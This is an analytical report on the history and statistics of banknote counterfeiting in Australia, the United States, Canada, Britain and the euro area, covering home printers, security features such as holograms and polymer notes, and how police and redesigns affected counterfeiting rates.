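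In 1966 Australia switched from pounds to dollars and issued new notes with a metal thread inside the paper and raised printing, which an offset press cannot reproduce because it lays ink flat. The authorities believed these features made the notes very hard to counterfeit, but less than a year later forged $10 notes were turning up in large numbers. People called them the "Times Bakery" notes, after a building in the design. On the forgeries, the horizontal lines on the building did not meet its vertical edge as they should have.

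The forgers needed only to find people who would not check for the raised printing or the thread. That was probably easier than usual in 1966, because Australians had used the new money for less than a year. A newspaper reported in 1967 that the gang had also given its passers a list of hints for passing the notes.

By 1974 the authorities had found forgeries worth about an eighth of the A$1 million that police originally estimated. If the forgery rate is reduced in proportion, it falls from several thousand parts per million to several hundred, similar to Australia's outbreak of 1921. The true figure was somewhat higher, since the gang's notes were apparently still appearing in shops in 1977.

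Police charged ten people in 1967, five of them from one family, and courts convicted seven. Jeffery Mutton, one of the leaders, received a ten-year sentence. The investigation went so badly that newspapers called for federal police to take over counterfeiting cases from the states, and the government agreed that December. The Reserve Bank offered a A$10,000 reward for information on future counterfeiters.

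Until the Reserve Bank of Australia's polymer research paid off, the best protection against offset forgery was that so few people could do it. A single gang could make most of a country's counterfeits, so arresting it solved most of the problem. In Britain, Stephen Jory and his associates made about £50 million in fake £20 notes in an Essex garage between 1994 and 1998, two-thirds of all the counterfeit money produced in the country, according to the Reserve Bank. Some were good enough that banks handed them out again. The police caught Jory, but by then people could make a passable note on an office machine.

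## What color copiers and inkjet printers did to counterfeiting in the United States

Color copiers and printers produced about $1 million in counterfeit US notes in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. Offset presses still produced 90 percent of counterfeits, but Secret Service agents told the National Research Council's 1993 committee that the amount made on copiers and printers had doubled every year since 1989.

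Inkjet printers were the fastest-growing source. Before October 1992 the agency had come across only a few notes made on them. In the next nine months it recorded 205 cases, each a set of identical notes, scattered across the country and apparently unrelated. They totaled 2,283 notes with a face value of about $66,000, or roughly $320 a case. More than half the cases involved $20 notes, and in 41 of those the forger had passed only one or two. The largest case had 432 notes, which the committee thought looked more like the work of a petty criminal than of a casual forger.

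The average color copier cost $36,000 in 1987, but by 1993 one model sold for $13,500. The committee expected that by 1995 a home computer with a scanner and a color printer would cost about $2,500, and that Americans would have about 4.9 million color printers attached to their computers, compared with 30,000 color copiers in use in 1992. Because it expected so many printers to be in use, it ranked casual forgers as the greatest threat to the currency.

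### How much of the warning came true

The committee did not estimate how much money casual forgers would print. A simple extrapolation, made here and not by the committee, takes the middle of the 1992 range and lets it go on doubling:

counterfeits in year t = $7 million × 2^(t − 1992)

According to the Boston Fed's *Making Money Keeps Getting Easier* (2000), digitally made counterfeits came to $72 million in 1999. That was a tenfold rise in seven years, or a doubling about every two years. If the total had doubled every year, it would have reached $896 million in 1999 and about $1.8 billion in 2000.

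The growth then stopped. In fiscal year 2005, the Secret Service recorded $31.3 million in digitally made counterfeits passed in the United States and another $6.7 million seized there, according to data it gave the National Research Council for its 2006 study. Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014) reports that forgers used inkjet or laser printers to make nearly 60 percent of the $88.7 million in counterfeits recovered in the country in fiscal 2013. That is about $53 million, less than in 1999.

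The extrapolation was never a good forecast, because it projected a decade of growth from three years that began at a tiny base. It is still a useful test, because the equipment did become as cheap and common as the committee feared. According to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a professional image-processing system cost about $1 million in 1981, and by 2007 a home computer and software costing less than $2,000 could do far more. If the cost of copying were all that held forgers back, counterfeiting should have increased enormously.

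The committee correctly predicted which method forgers would adopt. In fiscal 2005, digital methods accounted for 54 percent, by value, of the counterfeits detected in the United States. The Secret Service and the 2006 study both put the share at less than 1 percent in 1995.

The 1995 figure is probably too low, or leaves out copiers. Copiers produced $2 million in counterfeits in 1991, already about 2 percent of the $104 million that the Secret Service recorded that year, and their output at least tripled the next year. The Boston Fed puts the 1995 share at 10 percent, which fits the earlier figures much better. Even starting from 10 percent, the share rose fivefold in a decade.

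### Police intercepted less, and the public lost more

In 1991 the Secret Service seized $87 million in counterfeit notes before anyone could spend them, and $17.1 million got into circulation in the United States. By fiscal 2005 the pattern had reversed, with $14.7 million seized within the country and $56.2 million getting into circulation.

The $87 million seized in 1991 may include notes that police found abroad, which would exaggerate the later fall in the share of counterfeits seized before they circulated. The 1993 committee wrote that the $17.1 million that reached circulation was 25 percent of the counterfeits made in the United States. If so, domestic forgers made about $68 million, and police seized about $51 million of it at home. On those figures, police intercepted 75 percent of domestic counterfeits in 1991 and 21 percent in 2005. The Boston Fed reports 70 percent for 1995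 and 26 percent for 2000, so most of the fall came in those five years, when home color printers were spreading.

Home printing explains much of the fall in the domestic seizure rate, because it leaves no stockpile to raid. Within the United States in 2005, police seized 17 percent of inkjet counterfeits by value, compared with 42 percent of those made by domestic offset printers. The rate was even lower for notes from foreign offset printers. Americans accepted $21.2 million of these notes, and police seized only $1.3 million inside the country. Police seized another $12 million abroad, before the notes left for the United States. Imports therefore also helped to lower the domestic seizure rate.

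Domestic forgers appear to have produced less counterfeit money in 2005 than in 1991, despite cheaper equipment. Digital counterfeits and those from domestic offset presses totaled about $50 million in 2005, counting notes passed and seized at home and abroad, compared with an implied $68 million in 1991. Home printers had mostly replaced offset shops without adding to the total. Casual forgers did, however, gain a much better chance of passing their notes before the police found them.

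Seizure totals are a shaky measure, though, because sources disagree and one large raid can change a year's total. For fiscal 2005, the National Research Council's figures add up to $35 million seized worldwide, while *Counterfeit Deterrence*, a fact sheet from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the Secret Service, gives nearly $53 million. In *How the crime of counterfeiting is making a comeback*, Mihalek (2024), a retired Secret Service agent, puts seizures at more than half a billion dollars in 2020 and nearly $22 million in the year before he wrote. His second figure does not match the Secret Service's *FY 2023 Annual Report*, which gives more than $41.5 million. Passed notes are a better measure because each one cost somebody money and the law requires banks to hand them over.

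### Five classes of counterfeiter

The 1993 committee divided counterfeiters into opportunists, petty criminals and professionals. The National Research Council's 2006 study used five classes, adding people who alter notes by hand and separating forgers who work for a government from other professionals.

| Class | Tools | Output | Who passes the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Hand artistry, such as pasting new numbers on a note | Very small | The forger |
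| Hobbyist | Home or office equipment | Small, as needed | The forger or friends |
| Petty criminal | The same, plus special paper and inks | Small to moderate, often over years | The forger or criminal associates |
| Professional | Offset presses, high-end inkjet printers | Large | Criminal networks |
| State-sponsored | The same kind of presses and materials a government uses | Large | Legitimate and criminal networks, often people who do not know |

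Digital tools helped hobbyists and petty criminals most. The committee described the typical hobbyist as about 18 years old, working alone and using equipment he had bought for some other purpose. Some printed only one side of the note, while others spent hours correcting colors and lining up the front with the back. They usually made $20 notes, because cashiers expect them. Petty criminals used the same machines but intended to keep counterfeiting, and they traded tips online on how to improve their notes and what to do when a cashier became suspicious.

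Professionals gained less, since they could already print well. The 1993 committee expected them to use scanned images to make offset plates more cheaply. The 2006 committee thought they might use the internet to find materials and distributors, but it worried more that a petty criminal could now reach a professional's scale without criminal contacts. Primitive and state-sponsored forgers had no use for digital equipment.

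The National Research Council's 2007 study renamed hobbyists "opportunists", which is the better word for somebody committing a felony.

These classes are less reliable than the dollar figures attached to them. The Secret Service sorted counterfeits by printing method, and the committee then assigned all inkjet and copier notes to hobbyists and petty criminals together. Nobody knows how much each group made. The Boston Fed reported that juveniles were involved in 17 percent of the cases of computer-printed notes, and a Secret Service official told the bank that street gangs were taking up digital counterfeiting too.

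Much of the digital forgers' output was in $100 notes, which also casts doubt on the picture of a teenager printing $20s. Judson and Porter (2010), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation Worldwide*, estimate that about $40 million of the counterfeits passed in the United States in fiscal 2005 were $100 notes and about $16 million were other denominations. Since digital forgers accounted for $31 million, at least $15 million of their output must have been in $100s.

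Nextgov describes one counterfeiter, a woman who reprinted genuine $5 notes as $50s and $100s on a Hewlett-Packard printer and made up to $20,000 in two years. By comparison, Stephen Jory's gang made about £50 million in four years using an offset press.

### The latest figures

People in the United States accepted $102 million in counterfeits in fiscal 2023, the latest year with official estimates, up from $39.7 million in 2000. These figures come from *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson 2025), a Federal Reserve paper based on Secret Service data. The total grew in nearly every period reported, although it barely moved between 2012 and 2016.

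Passed counterfeits rose by about 5.7 percent a year from 1991 to 2023. That long-run growth looks unremarkable because the Secret Service was already reporting growth in counterfeiting of 4 to 6 percent a year in 1993, before home color printers were common.

The amount of genuine money also grew, so the table shows the counterfeits passed in the United States divided by all the dollar notes in circulation, at home and abroad. The circulation figures up to 2005 come from the U.S. Treasury's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006).

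| Year | Passed in the US | Notes in circulation | Passed per million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | $17.1 million | $268 billion (end of 1990) | $64 |
| 2000 | $39.7 million | $564 billion | $70 |
| 2004 | $43.4 million | $720 billion | $60 |
| 2005 | $56.2 million | $759 billion | $74 |
| 2023 | $102.0 million | $2,300 billion | $44 |

The rate for money held in the United States would be at least twice as high, because foreigners hold half or more of all dollars. The trend matters more here than the level, and the rate was flat from 1991 to 2005, while home printers went from rare to common. By 2023 it had fallen by about 40 percent.

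This is a different measure from the 5 ppm that the National Research Council reported for the dollar. A representative of De La Rue gave the committee that figure as a single estimate for 2002, and nobody has published a yearly series. Federal Reserve machines, which check the notes that banks deposit, found 41.3 counterfeits per million $100 notes in 2000 and 21.1 in 2004. The representative's 2002 rate for the $100 note, 30 per million, falls between them, so the 5 ppm is probably the machines' average for all denominations. If so, it leaves out most counterfeits, because shops and commercial banks catch them first.

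Judson also estimates how much counterfeit money is in circulation at any moment. The method is simple if forgers pass notes at a steady rate:

stock of counterfeits = value passed in a year × average life of a counterfeit in years

Secret Service investigators think that a counterfeit rarely survives more than a couple of transactions, and Judson assumes that the average one lasts about a month. At $102 million a year, that implies about $8.5 million in circulation at any time. After allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that the total is most likely about $15 million, or one counterfeit for every 80,000 genuine notes in domestic circulation, and at most $30 million.

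In 2006 the U.S. Treasury estimated that one note in 10,000 was counterfeit. Some of the improvement since then comes from assuming that counterfeits circulate for less time. Judson and Porter, working from 2005 data, thought a counterfeit lasted a few months. Cutting three months to one reduces the estimated stock by two-thirds, even if forgers print as much as before. The fall in the amount of counterfeit money passed per dollar in circulation does not depend on that assumption, so it is better evidence that counterfeiting declined.

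Like ppm, though, that amount falls when people hoard dollars, and demand for dollars rose sharply abroad and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Loss per person, which avoids this problem, rose from about 20 cents per US resident in 2005 to 30 cents in 2023. Consumer prices rose by a little over half in that time, so the loss hardly changed in real terms. Depending on the measure, counterfeiting has either fallen moderately since 2005 or stayed about the same.

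### Why counterfeiting did not explode

Among the measures against counterfeiting, redesigning the notes has the best statistical evidence in its favor. In March 1996 the government issued a new $100 note, the first major redesign of US currency in nearly seventy years, followed by new versions of lower denominations. The new notes had features that a scanner and printer cannot reproduce, such as a watermark and color-shifting ink. Among the $100 notes that the Federal Reserve checked, counterfeits fell from 56.7 per million in 1996 to 21.1 in 2004 and 7.6 in 2023. Judson thinks the redesigns and public education campaigns about them probably explain at least part of the fall.

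The Federal Reserve's count overstates the improvement, however. The Secret Service received about five times as many passed counterfeits as the Federal Reserve found around 2005, and about thirty times as many by 2023. Shops and commercial banks therefore seem to have been catching a larger share before the notes reached the Federal Reserve, which lowers its rate even if forgers are just as busy. The value of counterfeit $100 notes passed in the United States fell from about $73 for every million dollars in $100 notes in 2005 to $41 in 2023, a substantial fall but a smaller one than the Federal Reserve's machines recorded.

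The redesign also did little against the crudest forgers. The government never withdrew the old notes, and in 2000 most of the counterfeits that the Boston Fed found still imitated the old design. Forgers were copying the new design, features included, within months, but *Counterfeit Deterrence* concedes that they often leave the features out and hope that nobody checks. In fiscal 2002 more than 95 percent of the counterfeit notes of $20 and below were crude copies that anyone with minimal training could have spotted, according to Judson and Porter. In 2023 the share was still nearly 90 percent. Watermarks cannot explain why there were not far more of these crude copies, because forgers were passing them without watermarks.

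Domestic forgers used to copy the $20 more than any other note, but in fiscal 2023 people accepted about 760,000 fake $100s, worth $76 million, and about 700,000 fake $20s, worth $14 million. Higher-quality counterfeits of notes worth $20 or less came to less than $2 million.

The 2006 committee gave most of the credit for the dollar's low counterfeiting rate to the Secret Service. The closing of counterfeiting operations in Colombia and Bulgaria supports this view. The Secret Service estimated around 2000 that up to a third of the counterfeits circulating in the United States came from Colombia. But the committee supported its view by comparing about $100 million seized in 2004 with less than $15 million passed, although the same study elsewhere put passed notes at $40 million to $50 million a year in the United States alone.

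Police did better against casual forgers than the 1993 committee had expected. In fiscal 2001, 93 percent of the counterfeiting operations that the authorities shut down were digital, up from less than 20 percent in 1995. The Secret Service made 3,717 arrests in the United States in 2005 and more than 3,600 in fiscal 2013, and about 97 percent of its prosecutions in 2005 ended in conviction. Many of the youngest forgers were easy to find. The Boston Fed describes three friends who each paid for a hamburger with a homemade $20 note at the same McDonald's on the same day. The notes ended up in one drawer, and a cashier remembered one of the customers. Police usually arrived after the shopkeeper had already lost the money, but catching people after their first few hundred dollars probably kept many from becoming regular counterfeiters.

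Reduced use of cash does little to explain why counterfeiting did not surge as predicted. The value of notes in circulation more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2023, even as electronic payments became cheaper and easier. People may well pay in cash less often in shops, which would leave forgers fewer cashiers to fool and could help explain the slow growth in counterfeiting since 2012. But it cannot explain the absence of a surge in the 1990s and early 2000s.

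A simpler explanation is that cheap printers made counterfeit notes cheaper to produce but no easier to pass. Hobbyists pass their notes themselves or through friends, and a counterfeit seldom passes more than once. Someone with a $1,000 printer can make hundreds of notes in a weekend but still has to hand each one to a cashier, and the more he passes in one area, the more likely someone is to remember him. Professionals use networks to pass more notes, but the networks expose them to the police. Copy blocking may also have discouraged some people, though nobody has separated its effect from that of the new designs.

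Some would-be counterfeiters may have chosen another crime. In 2005 cheque fraud cost US commercial banks about $1 billion, nearly 20 times the losses from counterfeit notes. Card fraud cost Americans an estimated $12 billion in 2021, more than 100 times as much as counterfeiting. A thief who was good with computers had little reason to print fake notes, but there are no figures for how many people switched, so displacement remains a guess.

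## Holograms, polymer notes and other hard-to-copy features

In 1996, the United States issued a redesigned $100 note, and Australia completed its switch to plastic, becoming the first country to print all its notes on it. Both countries relied on properties of a note that do not show up in a picture of it.

### What a scanner misses

A flatbed scanner lights a document from a fixed angle and records how much red, green and blue light each point reflects. A printer then approximates those colors with dots of cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink. The copy can match a genuine note very closely as long as nobody tilts or touches it.

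A hologram looks different from different angles. Its surface has microscopic ridges, about as far apart as the wavelength of light, which send each color off in its own direction. For light that strikes the surface straight on,

sin θ = λ / d

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between ridges and θ is the angle at which the light leaves. If the ridges are 1,000 nanometers apart, blue light leaves at about 27 degrees and red light at about 41. By varying the spacing and direction of the ridges, a designer can make one image appear from one angle and another image from a second. A scanner records a single view, and a printer turns it into a flat patch that stays the same however the holder tilts it.

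Color-shifting ink contains flakes made of very thin transparent layers. Light reflects from the top and the bottom of each layer, and the two reflections reinforce each other at a wavelength of roughly

λ = 2 × n × t × cos θ

where t is the layer's thickness, n is how strongly it slows light and θ is the angle at which light crosses it. Tilting the note increases θ and shortens the wavelength. An ink that looks copper-colored from directly above, at 620 nanometers, reflects about 540 nanometers when light crosses the layer at 30 degrees, and that is green. Ordinary ink has one color at every angle.

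A watermark is a pattern of thicker and thinner paper that shows only when light passes through the note, so a scanner, which records reflected light, cannot capture it. Raised printing, called intaglio, comes from a press that forces the paper into ink-filled grooves, leaving ridges that a finger can feel. An office printer lays its ink almost flat. A clear window contains no paper, so a forger who prints on paper has to cut a hole and fill it with something transparent.

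The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2019) describes a seven-pointed star on Australia's first polymer $50 note. Four points are printed on one side and three on the other, and they combine when someone holds the note to the light. A home printer has to print the two sides separately and seldom lines them up well enough. On the newer $50 note, a black swan in the clear window moves its wings and the number 50 changes direction as the holder tilts the note.

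The bank found that forgers rarely reproduced the star, the tiny lettering or the raised ink successfully. They have had more success with holograms.

### Holograms on cards and banknotes

Mastercard began putting holograms on its payment cards in 1983, and banknotes with similar images followed at the end of the decade. Euro notes have carried holograms since they entered circulation in 2002. According to the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006*, Canada began adding a metallic holographic stripe to its notes in 2004, along with a watermark portrait, a color-shifting thread and a number that looks complete only when the note is held up to the light.

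The stripe did not protect the $100 note for long. In 2008 forgers passed more than 63,700 copies with a face value of over C$6.3 million, mostly in Toronto and Montréal, according to the Bank of Canada's *Affidavit regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), which courts use when sentencing counterfeiters. About 7 percent of shops in Toronto and 8 percent in Montréal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes.

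A gang in Britain copied the paper £20 note on a commercial offset press and imitated its holographic stripe with hot foil stamping, which presses shiny foil onto paper. Currency News, a trade newsletter for the banknote industry, rates these counterfeits as high quality. Police closed the operation in 2019. That year, they and other authorities seized 536,000 fake notes in bulk, more than the number that reached circulation. Foil shines under shop lights much as a hologram does, so a cashier who looks only for something shiny will accept it. To catch the forgery, the cashier has to know how the image should change when the note is tilted.

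Even a perfect hologram protects a payment card only when someone looks at it. A thief who copies the data from a card's magnetic stripe can use it in a machine that doesn't check the hologram. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2017) reports that criminals used counterfeit or skimmed Australian cards for about A$24 million of fraudulent transactions in Australia in the year to June 2016, compared with A$1.7 million in counterfeit notes. It also found that this kind of card fraud had cost more than counterfeit cash every year since 2006, when the card data began.

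### Which features stop which forgers

The National Research Council's 2006 study rated 17 features of US notes by how well each deterred five classes of counterfeiter, from people who alter notes by hand to forgers working for a government. The table gives a selection, with a dash where the committee saw no deterrent value.

| Feature | Primitive | Hobbyist | Petty criminal | Professional | State-sponsored |
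|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | High | High | Good | Low | Low |
| Raised printing | High | High | Good | Low | – |
| Color-shifting ink | High | Good | Good | Low | – |
| Plastic strip in the paper | High | Good | Good | Some | – |
| Feel of the note | High | Good | Good | Some | – |
| Tiny raised lettering | High | Some | Low | – | – |
| Magnetic ink, read by machines | High | High | Good | Some | – |

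The ratings fall from left to right in every row. No feature on the note was more than a moderate obstacle to a professional, who can buy or steal special materials, and a state can run the same presses. The committee expected police work and political pressure to deal with those two groups.

The committee based these ratings on reasoning about each group's equipment, not on tests, and called them "highly qualitative". The ratings also measure how hard a feature is to copy, not whether it prevents a forgery from passing. Hobbyists and petty criminals made 56 percent of the counterfeits passed in the United States in 2005, although the watermark and raised printing were supposed to work well against them. Many left the features out or made rough versions with craft supplies. Others started with a genuine note of low value, which has the right feel and may have a real watermark and strip, though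 for the wrong denomination.

The committee concluded that security features were not enough and that someone also had to stop obvious fakes at the counter. Polymer notes could make fakes more obvious, because a cashier can tell plastic from paper by touch.

### Australia's polymer notes

After the Times Bakery forgeries of 1966, the Reserve Bank of Australia asked government scientists to design a much more secure banknote. Mitchell writes in *Counterfeiters Turn their Attention to Polymer* that, several years into the work, a visitor from Japan gave them a business card printed on plastic. The bank issued a commemorative plastic note in 1988 and a full series between 1992 and 1996.

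Counterfeiting rose in the early 1990s and reached 16 counterfeits per million genuine notes in 1996, then fell to about 5 to 10 per million in the early 2000s. It helped that the new polymer notes arrived just before color printers became common in homes. The first forgeries on plastic appeared in 1997, but the forgers had used slow, traditional printing methods, and most counterfeiters kept using paper for more than a decade.

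That changed around 2010, when better equipment let forgers print on plastic in volume. The counterfeiting rate rose until it peaked in 2015. The Reserve Bank reported that peak as 25 ppm in 2017, 26 in 2019 and 27 in 2022. DBnomics' *Detected Australian counterfeits by denomination* explains that forgeries can take a long time to reach the bank, which revises its counts upward. These late arrivals probably account for the differences.

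In 2016, 26,486 of the 31,682 counterfeits found were $50 notes. That was 40 for every million genuine $50s, compared with 14 for the $100 and 3 for the $20. The $50 attracts forgers because it is worth more than a $20 and, since it comes out of cash machines, people rarely check it. A few groups were responsible for much of the counterfeiting, and each released its notes over a few months, so the number of fakes rose sharply in 2001–02, 2010 and 2014–15.

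By 2021 the counterfeiting rate had fallen to 9 ppm, about 17,000 notes worth A$1.3 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Recent Trends in Banknote Counterfeiting* (2022) reports that about 60 percent of counterfeits were on polymer, up from just over 20 percent a decade earlier. At first the polymer counterfeits were better than the paper ones. As printing got cheaper, people began making poor copies on polymer too, and in 2021 the average quality of counterfeits was the lowest in ten years.

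### How much the second series helped

The Reserve Bank of Australia began planning a second series of polymer notes in 2007, after police in Colombia caught a gang printing Australian $100 notes on plastic film. It issued the new $5 in 2016, the new $50 in October 2018 and the last denomination in 2020. The upgrade cost roughly A$37 million. By 2022 the bank had found only about 50 counterfeits of the new notes, all of low quality.

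Forgers could still copy the old series, which remained in circulation. The bank thought this would get harder as old notes became rarer and attracted more attention. It tested the idea on monthly data from 2016 onward, using a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. In simplified form the model was

counterfeits = a × new notes' share + b × cash deposited + denomination effect + year effect + error

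The new notes' share is the percentage of a denomination's notes in circulation that belong to the new series. Cash deposited is the value of notes arriving at cash depots, used as a proxy for cash spending. The denomination effect accounts for lasting differences between denominations, such as $20s and $50s. The year effect accounts for anything that raised or lowered counterfeiting of all denominations in the same year, such as lockdowns.

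For the $50 and $100, a rise of ten percentage points in the new notes' share was associated with about 70 fewer counterfeits a month, or 5 percent of the recent total, and the estimate is statistically strong. For lower denominations, the estimated reduction was about one a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Forgers passed only 466 fake $20s in 2016, about 39 a month, and even fewer $5s and $10s, so there was little counterfeiting to reduce.

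By a rough calculation from this estimate, the new notes account for less than a quarter of the fall in fake $50s. They made up about half of all $50s by 2022, and at 7 fewer counterfeits a month for each percentage point, that comes to about 350 fewer a month. Fake $50s fell by roughly 1,500 a month or more, from about 2,200 in 2016 to no more than 700 in 2021.

The bank attributes most of the decline between 2015 and 2019 to police, who closed several large operations. The regression's year effects are the same for every denomination, so they cannot account for the arrest of a gang that prints only $50s. If such arrests happen while the new $50 is spreading, the new note's estimated effect will include some of the drop caused by the arrests. Counterfeiting of the $50 was already falling before the upgrade, so the figure of 70 may be too high.

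Lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic also reduced counterfeiting by closing the shops where people pass forgeries. The bank compared states with and without long lockdowns and estimated that lockdowns reduced counterfeits by about 7 percent. In both of its models, an extra A$1 billion in cash deposits was associated with about 100 more counterfeits a month. Australians were switching to electronic payments, so falling cash use probably also explains some of the long decline in counterfeiting.

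In 2020 the $100 overtook the $50 as the most counterfeited note. The bank suspected that one forger who specialized in the old $100 was largely responsible. Only a tenth of $100 notes were from the new series, so an old design looked more normal in that denomination than in any other. The forger's reason for choosing it is unknown, but the choice is consistent with displacement between denominations of the same currency.

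Forgeries made abroad are a newer problem for Australia. Mitchell's *Surge in Australian Counterfeits from Asia* reports that border officers seized 57 packages containing A$191,130 in fake notes in the first six weeks of 2026. Over 14 months they found more than A$2.5 million, almost twice the value of all the counterfeits detected in circulation in 2021. The official counterfeiting rate leaves out these seized notes. OverSixty, an Australian news site, reports that border officials think the quality is improving and that the Reserve Bank believes 3D printing and AI may be helping forgers copy security features. 3D printing is the more believable of the two, since AI is good at producing pictures, which forgers could already copy easily.

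### Canada, Britain and the euro area

The earliest figures for the pound and the euro in the table below come from the National Research Council's 2006 study. The study's figure of 1,000 ppm for the Canadian dollar is probably wrong. The Bank of Canada counted 326 ppm in 2005, and the highest rate on record is 470 ppm, in 2004.

| | Around 2005 | Highest reported | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 326 | 470 (2004) | about 17 (2025) |
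| United Kingdom | 160 | over 300 (2008) | 41 (2025) |
| Euro area | 65 | not available | 14 (2025) |
| Australia | 5–10 | 27 (2015) | 9 (2021) |

The Canadian figure for 2025 is this report's estimate. It is based on the Bank of Canada's 2024 rate of 9 ppm and on changes the following year, when the number of counterfeits passed rose by 88 percent and the value of genuine notes grew by 2 percent.

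Canada's counterfeiting rate more than halved before the country had any polymer notes, falling from 470 ppm in 2004 to 221 in 2006 as the Bank of Canada issued its striped notes and quickly replaced old ones. By the end of 2006, 87 percent of notes in active circulation were from the new series, excluding the $5, which the bank had only just upgraded. The bank also credited police raids, tougher courts and better checking by shops. A wave of fake $100s followed in 2008.

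Canada began issuing polymer notes in 2011. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes* reports that when they made up three-quarters of the notes in circulation, their counterfeiting rate was only 0.56 parts per million (ppm). The overall rate in 2014 was still 36 ppm, so almost all the forgeries must have imitated the old paper notes. In 2015 the number of counterfeits fell by nearly three-quarters.

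Counterfeits of Canada's polymer notes rose from about 6,500 in 2016 to 28,400 in 2019, when they made up 84 percent of all counterfeits, according to Bank of Canada data. Forgers had moved on to the new design as the old one disappeared.

The kind of forger changed as well. *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*, published by the RCMP, Canada's national police, records how each passed or seized counterfeit was printed. In 2014 only 201 of about 76,000 came from offset presses, and nearly all the rest came from inkjet and laser printers. In 2025 offset presses made 121,000 out of 197,000. This is roughly what one would expect from the 2006 American ratings, since the new features were a bigger obstacle to hobbyists than to professionals. But forgers still use home printers, and inkjet counterfeits increased sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 figures are provisional,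 and police seized almost 155,000 of that year's counterfeits before they reached a shop.

Britain replaced its paper notes one denomination at a time, which makes the effect of polymer easier to see. The polymer £5 came out in September 2016, the £10 a year later, the £20 in early 2020 and the £50 in 2021. According to the Bank of England's *Banknote statistics*, the rate of counterfeits found for the £10 fell from about 54 per million in 2017 to about 3 per million in 2019. The rate for the £20, which was still paper, stayed close to 200 over the same period. Police raids and falling cash use would have affected both notes, so polymer is the best explanation for the difference. In the early years, people reported fewer than five polymer fakes a month of the £5 and £10 combined, according to Central Banking's *Polymer banknotes caused sharp fall in UK counterfeits*.

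Polymer's effect on £20 forgery is harder to judge. Fakes fell from 405,000 in 2019 to 159,000 in 2020, but the new note came out just before the first lockdown, and police had shut down the gang with the foil stripes the year before. The Bank of England's *Counterfeit banknotes* attributes the general decline since 2019 to polymer notes, the withdrawal of paper ones, police action and electronic payments, without separating their effects.

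In 2024 the United Kingdom recorded its lowest number of counterfeit banknotes in more than 30 years, according to Retra (2026), a British retailers' association. The count doubled from 99,000 to 200,000 in 2025. Fake £20s rose from 87,000 to 178,000 and fake £10s from 5,000 to 15,000. The Bank of England had withdrawn its last paper notes in 2022, so most of the fakes must be copies of polymer notes. The counterfeiting rate for the £20 is still a third of what it was when the note was paper.

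Without switching to polymer, the euro did about as well as the pound. The European Central Bank issued a second series, still on cotton paper, between 2013 and 2019, and the counterfeiting rate fell from 65 ppm in 2005 to 14 in 2025, a drop of 78 percent, compared with 74 percent for the pound. Counterfeits had been rising since 2021 but fell by a fifth in 2025, according to Mitchell's *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse*. In Germany, they fell by another 4 percent in the first half of 2026 from the previous half-year, although fake €100 notes increased, according to the Bundesbank's *Fewer counterfeits in circulation*.

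Some of the improvement in all these countries would probably have happened without a redesign. Central banks tend to redesign their notes after a bad outbreak, and bad outbreaks usually end, because police catch the gang or the gang stops. The countries with the biggest falls before 2017 were Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United Kingdom, where rates had all peaked above 100 ppm at some point.

Hoarding lowers these rates too, as it does the dollar's. British counterfeits per million notes fell by about 70 percent between 2014 and 2025, but the number of counterfeits fell by only 55 percent. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting* argues that the risk falls mostly on the 1.5 million British adults who do most of their daily shopping in cash, and that central banks should divide the number of counterfeits by the cash people spend, rather than by all the notes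 in circulation.

### How long a feature lasts

Large-scale copying of new features has followed their introduction by about 4 to 18 years. The dates in the third column are approximate because forgeries build up gradually.

| Feature | Issued | Copied in quantity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's holographic stripe ($100) | 2004 | 2008 | 4 |
| Britain's polymer £20 | 2020 | 2025 | 5 |
| Canada's polymer series | 2011 | 2018 | 7 |
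| Romania's polymer series | about 2005 | from 2014 | about 9 |
| Australia's first polymer series | 1992–96 | 2010 | 14–18 |

The oldest polymer notes resisted forgery longest, which fits the central banks' view that forgers now defeat security features sooner. Australia's notes were not better designed than Britain's, but when Australia issued them, hardly anyone outside a specialist printing works could print on plastic. Forgers learned to do it around 2010, and counterfeits of Mexico's polymer 50-peso note became a problem that same year. How long a note resists forgery seems to depend on when forgers get a suitable tool, and a country that adopts polymer after that date gets a shorter period of protection.

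The Reserve Bank of Australia thinks a banknote design becomes easier to counterfeit the longer it is in use, because technology improves and forgers learn how to imitate that particular note. It now tries to upgrade its notes before counterfeiting becomes a serious problem. Canada is doing the same. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2025* announces a new $20 with better security features for early 2027 and a new $5 soon afterward, and work has begun on the features of the $50 and $100.

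Replacing notes this often is affordable. Canada's first polymer series cost close to C$20 million to develop and 23 cents a note to produce, compared with 10 cents for paper, but polymer notes last about four times as long, so they cost about 40 percent less for each year of use. The larger expense fell on banks, shops, casinos and vending companies, which spent an estimated C$100 million adjusting their machines to accept the new notes.

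A new note protects people only if the old one leaves circulation. Australia's forgers kept printing the old series while shops still accepted it, and American forgers did the same in 2000. Jamaica's central bank found 69 fake polymer notes in 2025, up from 19, but three times as many fakes of the old cotton notes, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports. The Bank of England withdrew each paper note within about a year or two of replacing it, which left forgers without an easy note to copy.

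Security features also depend on people checking them. Most counterfeit euros have no security features or only very poor imitations, according to the European Central Bank's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026), yet 444,000 counterfeits got into circulation that year. More than half of Australians rarely or never check their notes. When nobody checks, the features don't stop a forgery at the till, and machines find it later.

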